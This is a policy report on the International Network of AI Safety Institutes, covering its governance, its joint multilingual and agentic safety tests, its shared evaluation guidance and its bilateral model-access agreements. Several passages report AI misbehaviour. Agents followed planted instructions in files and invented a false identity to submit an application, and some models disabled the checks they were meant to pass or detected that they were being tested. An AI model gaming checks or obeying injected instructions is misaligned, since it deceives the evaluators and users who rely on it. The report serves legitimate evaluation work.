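The Network has no published charter, budget or admission rule, and there is no sign of a permanent secretariat. In late 2024 CSIS described its leadership as "horizontal" and its decisions as made by consensus or opting in "by default", since the Seoul statement did not address the subject. An opt-in arrangement lets a few institutes start a project without waiting for everyone, which suits a group with such unequal members, but it also lets a member ignore any project it dislikes. Consensus is harder because a joint document then needs the consent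 of both the European Union and the Trump administration.

Two groups had offered more formal designs before the launch. The Future Society wanted a secretariat to organize meetings, raise money and manage the admission of members, and it compared three options. A secretariat that rotated among countries would share influence but lose institutional memory. One based in a single country would be stable but might look biased. One hosted by an intergovernmental body such as the OECD or the United Nations would have better funding and legitimacy but more bureaucracy, and might focus less on frontier risks. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, IAPS preferred a mixture, in which the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats and one to three other members would take turns.

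The members settled for much less, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI wrote that it holds the role "in 2026", which may mean that the role rotates each year, although no published rule confirms this. The arrangement is cheap and can start work at once, but it makes the Network depend on the staff and goodwill of one national institute, and a new coordinator could bring new priorities.

The rules for admitting new members are even less settled. A government that wants to join, including China's, has no published standard to meet and no named body to apply to. CSIS recommended admitting countries that could show enough expertise to contribute, and offering partnerships to interested countries that could not. The only precedent is the choice of founding members, which two American cabinet members announced. Their list included a country without an institute and omitted two signatories of the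 Seoul statement.

### American participation since January 2025

The United States has stayed active in the Network's technical work, although a withdrawal would not have been surprising after the new administration left its institute out of the Paris summit in February 2025. It joined the other members in Vancouver that July and hosted them in San Diego in December. When the members published their points of agreement in February 2026, NIST said that these reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group.

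The United States has had some success in shaping the Network's methods. Britain runs the meetings, but the Network's first best practice guide is modeled mainly on American work. Members completed it in Seoul in July 2026 and wrote that it builds "most notably" on a NIST document. Leading in this way takes few resources, which suits a small office, and the influence may last longer than that of the chair, since evaluators can go on using a method whoever is in the White House. But other countries led the two papers that members published for the Vancouver meeting, Australia and Canada one and Singapore and Britain the other. The Americans have put their effort mainly into methods they were already developing at home.

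As of early December 2026, the Network's latest publicly recorded meeting was in Seoul. It took place alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, as the Vancouver meeting had a year earlier. The members have met roughly every six months, as CSIS had recommended, so another meeting around the turn of the year would fit that pattern. AISI wrote in July that the members would next work on further best practices, with particular attention to AI agents.

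On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The signatories recognize the part the Network can play in making evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible". They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

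Of the Network's ten members, only Canada and France have signed the declaration, which remains open to others. Britain, the Network's coordinator, did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States has been willing to help write the Network's test methods but has not joined the declaration's promise to publish test results.

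## Joint tests the network has run

Network members have published results from three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Each time, they were more interested in whether their methods agreed than in how the models scored. The models are now old and their scores out of date, but the mistakes members found in their own work still matter, because any body that wanted to act on a joint test would have to avoid them.

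| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed: one closed and one open for fraud and data leaks, two open for cybersecurity |
| Who ran the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia; Britain for cybersecurity | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for cybersecurity |
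| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 130,800 cybersecurity samples | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks, ten attempts each |
| Grading | Against known answers | For the language tests, one AI grader, with people checking it | Two AI graders, with people checking them; for cybersecurity, whether the agent solved the task |

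### Three institutes and one math test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes met weekly and used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The first consisted of grade-school math problems. The second tested reading comprehension and included questions the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. The third compared the model's performance in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy, but they mainly wanted practice at running a benchmark together.

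The math test was still useful because it exposed differences in how the three teams ran it. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, although the model had not changed. The remaining 1.6-point difference between Britain and the United States may be chance.

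The teams got different results on the reading test, though none of them had made a mistake. They used a score that combines how much of the correct answer the model gave with how little else it added. The American team spent extra time improving its prompts, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. The other two teams gave basic instructions. Singapore included four examples and got 77.5, while Britain included none and got 73.3. The American figure is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would see. If a law had set a limit at 80, the model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the other two.

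The members reported the spread of results across prompting strategies instead of choosing one strategy as the best. The spread gives more information about the model than any single score. The members also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, so that a team could not choose its method after seeing the answers.

Only the Americans ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may have caused part of the gap. An institute with native speakers could have written better examples, and the next exercise relied heavily on such institutes.

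### A test from start to finish

The language part of the second exercise, which Singapore and Japan led, is the easiest to follow from beginning to end. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, but the members did most of the work before the Paris summit of February 2025. The paper lists every member except the United States as a participant.

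The members first chose two open-weight models: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Using two let them distinguish a weakness in one developer's model from a more general problem. One model officially supported several of the test languages, and the other only English. The models appear in the results as Model A and Model B, with no indication of which is which.

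The members used three existing sets of prompts, 699 in total. The industry group MLCommons supplied 400 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A Japanese set supplied 48 about private and sensitive information. The other 251, adapted from a set by Meta, were designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Some of the prompts were harmless, because a model that refuses everything isn't very useful.

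The institutes then translated the material from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used both machine and human translation, had native speakers check the results, and produced more than 6,000 new prompts. For some languages, they translated only part of the material. The Cantonese set had about 150 prompts, and its translator had to make many corrections because the machine translation kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

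Singapore tried out various settings, then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. It used one run per language for the results because repeated runs in English and Japanese had been consistent enough. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts in slightly different computing environments. This was the closest the exercise came to an independent replication, but Vij and colleagues do not report how well the reruns matched Singapore's results.

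A third AI model, chosen from a different family than the two under test to avoid bias toward related models, marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Singapore then sent the answers and a grading guide to the other institutes, and each had people grade the answers in one to three languages. When a person disagreed with the AI grader, the person's judgment counted, and they wrote down the reason.

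Finally, the members compared the models' answers across languages. On average, people found 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. No language fell more than about 10 to 15 points below English. The models were weakest against the trick prompts, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Japan's own analysis, the tricks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, English surprisingly did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by as much as 14 points.

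Stricter grading in some countries could easily have skewed this comparison, so the members checked the cases where the English and non-English grades differed. In more than 80% of them, the model had given different answers. This is good evidence that institutes can divide a test by language and still get comparable results.

### Mistakes in translation and grading

The members also found many faults in the test, some of which came from translation. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer improper even if translated accurately.

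The models also often failed to answer in the language of the question. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and most of its other replies were in Mandarin. The Cantonese score therefore partly reflects answers in English and Mandarin. A Cantonese speaker may get the same mix from the model, but testers can learn little from the score about how safe its Cantonese answers are.

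The AI grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement arose when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader passed it because of the warning.

These percentages overstate how well the grader performed. Japan's institute published a fuller breakdown for 800 Japanese answers to the MLCommons prompts, 400 from each model. The AI grader accepted 59 of the 111 answers that people judged unacceptable, and it rejected none that people found acceptable. All of its errors on this point therefore made the models look safer, which is a problem for anyone using the results to decide whether to release a model.

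Human review also changed what the members could conclude. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first account of the exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts reviewed them and found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Without the review, the Network might have published a reassuring result that was partly due to its automated grader.

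Human graders were also not fully reliable. Four reviewers of the Korean answers disagreed in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed a grade on a second reading. A French grader thought one answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, while an English grader thought a very similar answer was not. The graders could also see which model had produced an answer and how the AI grader had graded it, and either could have swayed them. Japan's team recommended hiding both. In the third exercise, Singapore kept the automated grades off the main grading sheet, which met at least part of Japan's recommendation.

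The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part. Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 security puzzles, and on a set of questions France had developed for its own use. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes counted 800 samples for Cybench, from ten attempts at each puzzle in both English and Korean, and 130,000 for the French set, from ten attempts at each of 13,000 prompts. The members agreed on prompts before they started and all used Inspect, Britain's testing software, to read the records. They reported that this made the review faster than in November, when they had sorted out their differences afterward. The United States contributed to the analysis. The Network published lessons about method from this part but no scores.

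### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published the results to accompany the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), calls it the largest test the members had run. Nine members took part, again without the United States.

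Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The agents used 132 simulated tools, which imitated actions such as searching files or sending messages. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and some were chatbot questions reworded from "how would someone do this" to "do this". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The translators adapted some details to local life, for example by replacing Kenya's mobile payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one in the Hindi version.

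The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse. In other tasks the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a planted instruction, and the agent had to avoid carrying it out. Other innocent requests could also go wrong. For example, an agent asked to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password, had to leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

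On average, the larger, closed model passed 46% of the time and the smaller, open one 23%. Both figures are hard to interpret because an agent could fail either by doing harm or by being unable to complete the task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Translation could also cause failures, because a name in a task had to match the name in the tool's code. If only one had been translated, the agent could search for a record and find nothing. France's team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should look at each kind of task separately.

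Canada's work on Farsi shows how misleading such a number can be. Both models seemed to resist planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team concluded that they were probably just worse at operating the tools in Farsi, and so failed to finish the harmful tasks they had started. If that is right, the models would become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

This exercise used two AI graders, and they did worse than the single grader had with chatbot answers. One disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both were stricter. The second exercise used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but judging a long chain of actions is presumably harder than judging one answer.

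Human graders seem to have disagreed as well, even about English. The smaller model passed 28% of the innocent tasks in English according to Japan's section of the report, but 12% according to Australia's. There were only 25 such tasks, so the difference is four tasks. Seah and colleagues do not explain it, but different graders are the most likely cause, because Singapore ran the tests only once in each language.

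The testers counted at least seven cases in English where an agent's output treated the situation as a simulation. In one, an agent made up a false identity, submitted an application with it and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Unrealistic tools partly caused this behavior. It still weakens the results, because an agent that treats a task as an exercise may not behave as it would with a real customer's bank details.

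### Settings and broken tasks in the cybersecurity tests

Britain led the cybersecurity part. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results. The testers started from common settings, then changed one at a time to see how each change affected the results.

Most changes to the test setup made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect on how often the agents succeeded. Neither did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Ten attempts per task gave hardly more certainty than five. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, as one model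 solved about two-thirds of Intercode but only about a tenth of Cybench.

In the first exercise, a difference in the length limit had helped move a score by six points, but here a much larger change in a similar limit had almost no effect. Evaluators apparently can't know in advance which settings will matter for a given model and test. The members recommended trying several settings on a few tasks before the full run, and setting the limit past the point where extra text stops helping. A stronger model might well use the extra room.

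One setting that did matter was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it hurt the performance of one model but not the other. The affected model is Model E in the detailed analysis, but Model F in the summary of recommendations and in UK AISI's shorter account. The error does little harm here because the models are anonymous, but in a report about named products it would have attributed one company's weakness to another.

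The members also found broken tasks. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. The members also searched the records for signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A better agent could have worked around many of these faults. But they may have made both models look less capable than they were, which is again the worse kind of error in a test of dangerous skills.

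The exercise used CAISI's adaptation of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. It had helped lead the first exercise and contributed to part of the second. The reports give no reason for its absence from the third, which took place after the change of administration. Singapore and Britain led the largest joint test without the United States, which is relevant to any proposal for a US-led global body.

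### Why the models were mostly open, and what that leaves untried

Open-weight models suit joint testing because every institute can download the same version, run it with its own software and show the others the exact output without asking the developer. The math test depended on this, since the three teams found their error by reading one another's code and transcripts. The developer of an unreleased model might have objected to those exchanges, or at least wanted a say in them.

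The closed model in the third exercise is a partial exception. Seah and colleagues do not name it or say how Singapore got access, and an ordinary customer account may have been enough. The exercise shows that members can jointly study the behavior of at least one closed model, but not that ten governments could share a model before release, or a version with its safeguards removed, as Britain and the United States have done under their own agreements with developers.

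The tests did not affect any release. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were already public, and the Network warned in February 2025 against taking its results as a sign that a system was fit for release. Vij and colleagues list lessons for developers, such as checking safeguards in every language a model supports. None of the reports mentions a developer that changed or delayed a model because of a joint test.

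Time would be another obstacle. The first exercise, with three easy benchmarks and a single model, took parts of two months. The full report on the second came out in June 2025, four months after the summary. The 2026 American framework allows government access up to 30 days before a wider release, so a joint test like the second exercise would be unlikely to finish in time. The members could save weeks by reusing material they have already translated and corrected, but Singapore has put the prompts from the second exercise online, where developers can train on them.

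The Network doesn't seem to have run a fourth exercise. AISI mentioned none in its account of the Seoul meeting in July 2026, where the members presented evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. Judging by its publications, the Network has not yet tried its joint methods on any model released in 2026.

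## Agreeing on common evaluation methods

Two institutes can test the same model correctly and get different scores. In the Network's first joint exercise, three teams asked a model the same math questions and had to read one another's code to find out why their results differed. Common methods remove some of these differences and make the rest easier to explain. Since December 2025, the members have agreed on a list of principles and a guidance document, and four of them have written separately about questions they could not settle together.

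### Why competent institutes get different scores

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. No institute can test a model on every possible hacking problem, so each takes a sample, and one that happens to draw harder problems will report a lower score.

Much of the rest comes from elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ties the amount of elicitation to the purpose of the test. To learn what a skilled criminal could get out of a model, an evaluator might reword instructions that the model misread, give it a tool for running code, or let it reason longer before answering. To learn how the model will serve ordinary customers, the evaluator should do only what those customers would do.

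Other causes are easier to overlook. One institute may give the model a single attempt at each task while another gives it ten, or one may use human graders and the other an AI grader. In the Network's own exercises, AI graders often passed answers that people rejected. The company that hosts the model can also matter, because hosts sometimes run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can read. A model's answers can also vary from run to run even when the evaluator sets its randomness to zero, partly because of how the host's computers group requests.

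### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two institutes test the same model on hacking tasks. Each independently draws 200 tasks at random from the same large pool and gives the model one attempt per task. The model solves 84 tasks (42%) at the first institute and 100 (50%) at the second.

Chance in drawing the tasks affects both scores. The usual measure of this effect is the standard error, which for a share *p* of *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.5 percentage points for each institute. Because the draws are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the observed gap of 8 points, so it runs from about −2 to +18. This range includes zero, so the gap may be due to chance. However, the institutes have not shown that their methods agree, because the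 range also includes a gap of 15 points.

Now suppose that both use the same 200 tasks. Neither can have drawn an easier set, and only the tasks with different outcomes matter. Say the model solves 80 tasks in both tests, 4 only in the first institute's test and 20 only in the second's. The scores are still 42% and 50%, but the standard error of the difference is now √(24 − 16²/200)/200, or about 2.4 points, and the interval runs from about +3 to +13. Chance has become a poor explanation. The institutes also have 24 pairs of transcripts in which to look for a better one. (The improvement depends on the two tests mostly agreeing. If their outcomes matched no more often than those of two unrelated tests, the standard error would stay at 5 points.)

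Extra attempts alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that of the 200 tasks, the model always solves 60, never solves 80, and solves the other 60 on 40% of attempts. With one attempt per task, it solves 84 on average, or 42%. If the second institute allows two attempts and counts a task as solved when either succeeds, the average rises to 60 + 60 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 98 tasks (49%). With ten attempts it rises to about 60%, even though the model is the same. The 60% score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 42% score to a company that will run the model once and act on the result. An institute could also run ten attempts per task and report the average success rate. That would keep the expected score at 42% and make the measured score steadier, although the uncertainty from having only 200 tasks would remain.

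NIST has published statistical models that account for these sources of variation together, and tried them on 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks. The statistical models can estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source contributes to the variation. In many cases, they also estimate a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

### What the members agreed on in San Diego

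In February 2026 UK AISI published eight points of agreement from the members' December meeting in San Diego and their continuing work:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it, and say so in the report.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should fit the elicitation to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in expected use.
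- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- They should make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions, so that the results hold outside the test.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

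Few evaluators would object to any of these eight points, which is probably why ten governments could agree on them. The two institutes in the example could follow all of them and still report 42% and 50%. But their reports would include the number of tasks and attempts each had used, so readers could see that the scores did not necessarily conflict.

The members and the industry participants left five questions open, and individual members have since written about them:

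| Question left open | Member that has written about it |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use "risk models", theories of how the thing measured could lead to harm? | European Union |
| What should evaluators prioritize? | France |
| What information should they share or withhold? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada, briefly |
| How should they test whole AI systems? | Singapore |

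The European contribution is a post by the AI Office's safety unit. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* cites it on choosing which risks to test for. Each of these documents comes from a single member, so none of them commits the other nine members.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It deals with existing tests of what a model can do, because new evaluators are likely to start with those. It does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of AI agents, although the members say many of its practices also apply to agents. Governments want pre-release testing to provide much of what is missing, so the guidance is a modest start.

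Before looking for a benchmark, an evaluator writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The guidance recommends reading some of the benchmark's questions, checking that the best models do not already get nearly all of the questions right, and considering whether models may have seen the answers in training. It also warns that automation can tempt evaluators to measure whatever software can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

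Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always grade them the same way, but can vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and hide what it can do. This sensible compromise suggests that the two institutes in the example should first run all 400 answers through one grader. If the gap remains, they can stop arguing about grading and examine the tasks and elicitation methods.

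The Network's guidance is most specific about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may only be fitting them to those particular questions, so the guidance divides the questions into three separate sets. Perhaps two to five questions are for exploring how the model behaves, about 70–80% are for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% are for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the last set before final scoring. The guidance calls neglecting this separation one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

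In the worked example, this separation would leave only 40 to 60 of the 200 tasks for the final score. If each institute kept 50 tasks from its own draw, the standard error of the difference would double to about 10 points, and a gap of 8 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and evaluators with very many questions can use a smaller share for adjustment. But good questions about dangerous chemistry or biology are scarce. Under the guidance, evaluators should also make their own split where a benchmark has none. Two institutes that do this separately will score the model on different questions and lose the advantage of a shared test, so they would need to agree on the split beforehand.

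Evaluators should start with small runs and keep complete records, including those of any AI grader. The records should identify the model version, the host, the code and every relevant setting. The guidance refers evaluators to a joint paper by British and American institute staff on how to analyze such records. Evaluators should look for cheating, since models have found answers online or disabled the checks they were supposed to pass. They should also look for signs that the model has detected a test, though a model may do so without mentioning it.

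The guidance also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to check whether the host is running a damaged version of the model. This works well for a released model, but the only scores available for an unreleased one may be the developer's private figures. An institute that adjusts its setup until its results match those figures gives up some of its independence.

Preregistration, which means approving the experiments before testing begins, is a useful safeguard. It appears only in the glossary, which describes it as best practice, and the main text does not tell evaluators to do it.

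### The American draft behind it

CAISI released its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network's points of agreement came out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says they reflect CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American organizations. The Network took its three principles for designing a test from this draft: comparability, realism and control of costs.

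The Network's document differs from the American draft, however. It cites earlier work by UK AISI for its three-way division of questions, and a Singaporean handbook for some of its advice on business uses and graders. It uses the term "elicitation" where the American draft uses "performance optimization". The Network wrote mainly for outside evaluators, while CAISI also wrote for technical staff at developers and at companies that use AI.

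The American draft is broader than the Network's guidance. It deals with agents as well as language models, and has a full section on analyzing and reporting results, which the Network covers briefly but mostly leaves to others. An evaluator who wants the whole procedure therefore needs both documents. The American document was still a draft when the Network built on it, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since. If the final text changes much, the Network will have to revise its guidance or accept that the two documents give slightly different advice.

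CAISI took comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings from its researchers' recent work on the reliability of AI agents, which they considered directly relevant to the draft. In August, NIST released a draft of a broader framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which notes that test methods can vary greatly between uses of AI.

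### Singapore on testing whole systems

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with finished products, which add company documents, filters, memory and tools to a model. A model that invents a historical fact might invent a refund policy when it is part of a customer-service chatbot, or refund the wrong person if it has access to the payment system.

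The paper recommends testing such a product under conditions close to real use, with the same access, filters and tools its users have, but apart from live systems. Evaluators should also examine how the product reached its result. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, it makes sense to check each step in order. That check could be misleading for an agent with more freedom, because there may be several good ways to finish the job. It is better to check the outcome, such as whether the right file changed.

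There is no universal pass mark, so the paper offers two alternatives. Evaluators can name failures that they will not accept, however rarely they occur, and retest until the developer has fixed them. Or they can compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same work.

All this makes a test more relevant to one product but harder to compare with tests of other products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists comparability as an unsolved problem and asks for shared reporting standards. This is a problem for the Network because its members want results that mean the same thing in ten places, and realistic tests of a Kenyan payment assistant and a French legal assistant may have almost nothing in common.

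### Canada on what to disclose

Canada's paper recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can, including a test's purpose, methods, model settings and limitations, and any relationship with the developer that might bias them. It also recommends a confidence interval in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. Even if the rival got the same 83 right and four more, the evidence would be weak, because if two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

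For sensitive findings, ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should learn how a test worked without getting material that would help an attacker. Trusted bodies, such as governments, could receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The paper names the Network's members among those who might securely receive methods for getting past a model's safeguards. This is one member's suggestion, and the Network has no published procedure for it.

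The paper also recommends keeping a large share of test questions secret, as Scale AI does with its chemistry questions. Secrecy makes it harder for institutes to use the same tasks. One solution is to run the models wherever the questions are held. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a program that does something like this, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. The program prevents models from accessing the test data in advance. The Network could let one member hold each secret test and run it for the others, but they would have to trust that member's work.

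Canada thinks report templates are useful but should stay flexible. A template that is too rigid might encourage developers to tailor their work to it, but results would be hard to compare if it were too loose. The paper cites a CAISI template as an example but does not propose it as the standard.

### France on limited resources

Testing has become so expensive that some organizations can't afford it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs for one public leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how evaluators set up the agent. An institute with a few dozen staff can't test every model with every setup.

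France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to start with the decision that a test will inform. As AISI summarizes the paper, they should ask who will make that decision and which results would change it. They can then run a light test to see whether anything deserves a closer look, and should state the test's limits in the report.

This is good advice for most tests, but a light test of a dangerous ability can mislead. It will usually involve little elicitation, so a model may do badly on it and still be dangerous when someone tries harder to elicit the ability. An institute that stops there to save money could miss the danger. The Network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A reasonable rule would be to stop early when a light test finds a problem, but to be much more reluctant to stop when it finds nothing.

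### Who is supposed to use the guidance

The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations that test models they did not build. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is also for organizations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. The guidance is not binding, and the Network's members do not promise in it to follow the advice in their own tests.

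No developer or evaluator seems to have announced that it has adopted the guidance. Some may follow it without saying so, particularly as careful evaluators already did many of the things it recommends. Evaluators' most prominent joint demand since then has concerned their working conditions. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The signatories want evaluators to be open about their methods and findings, much as the Network does, but also to have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on the result. The Network's guidance offers little on either point, although a company that controls the report can make even a well-run test useless.

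Adoption would be easiest to see in test reports. An evaluator who follows the guidance will report the number of attempts, the settings, the grader and the uncertainty alongside the score. If institutes keep publishing percentages without these details, or find a gap between their results and cannot find the cause, the common methods will have failed in their main purpose.

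## Bilateral agreements and the sharing of unreleased models

An agreement between two institutes on how to test a model does not guarantee them access to unreleased models. Developers decide who gets access, and in 2026 the White House began to influence their decisions. Most sharing of unreleased models across borders has involved the United States and Britain. This sharing went fairly smoothly for two years, until the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

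### Who has agreed to share what

A developer that shares an unreleased model risks rivals learning about it too early, or criminals learning how to get past its safeguards. If it shares the model with one foreign institute, it can check the security arrangements itself and knows whom to call if something leaks. If it shares the model with all ten members of the Network, the model is only about as secure as it is with the most careless member. The members also include the European Union, which can investigate the developer. Governments have their own reason to prefer bilateral agreements. The United Kingdom and the United States, for example, have exchanged secrets for decades and can discuss a dangerous finding that neither would send to the whole Network.

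Even so, most bilateral agreements between institutes are about research and methods.

| Agreement | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the French research institute Inria | February 2024 | AI safety research |
| United States and Britain | April 2024 | Joint tests, research, access to models, exchange of staff |
| United States with Britain, Japan and South Korea, in three separate technology deals | September and October 2025 | Measurement and standards for AI, among many other subjects |
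| Britain and Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation, research findings |
| Britain and Germany | June 2026 | A joint statement on making advanced AI safe and understanding its risks |

The American-British memorandum of 2024 went furthest. According to UK AISI's summary, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and "share model access". But neither government owned a frontier model, so keeping that promise depended on companies that had not signed the memorandum.

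The 2025 technology deals are broad political documents that also cover subjects such as quantum computing. Under each deal, CAISI and the partner country's institute are to work together on measuring advanced models and on standards. The deals are statements of intent and do not oblige any company to share a model. The US paused the British deal in December 2025 over a trade dispute, but the two institutes kept working together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

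Each institute gets access to unreleased models through its own agreements with developers. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards. CAISI's agreement with Microsoft became public the same day, and a spokesperson confirmed that the American center's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A new model therefore reaches the British and American testers by separate routes. The agreement between the institutes mainly allows them to share findings, and it gives Britain little protection if someone in Washington pressures the developer.

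### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

At first the institutes shared only results. In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British testers passed their results to the American institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that the British access was "maximally shallow". In its release document, Anthropic described its techniques for stopping the model from refusing as internal, so it is reasonable to infer that the outside testers did not have them. If so, the American institute received results from a test that could have missed dangerous skills because the model refused to answer.

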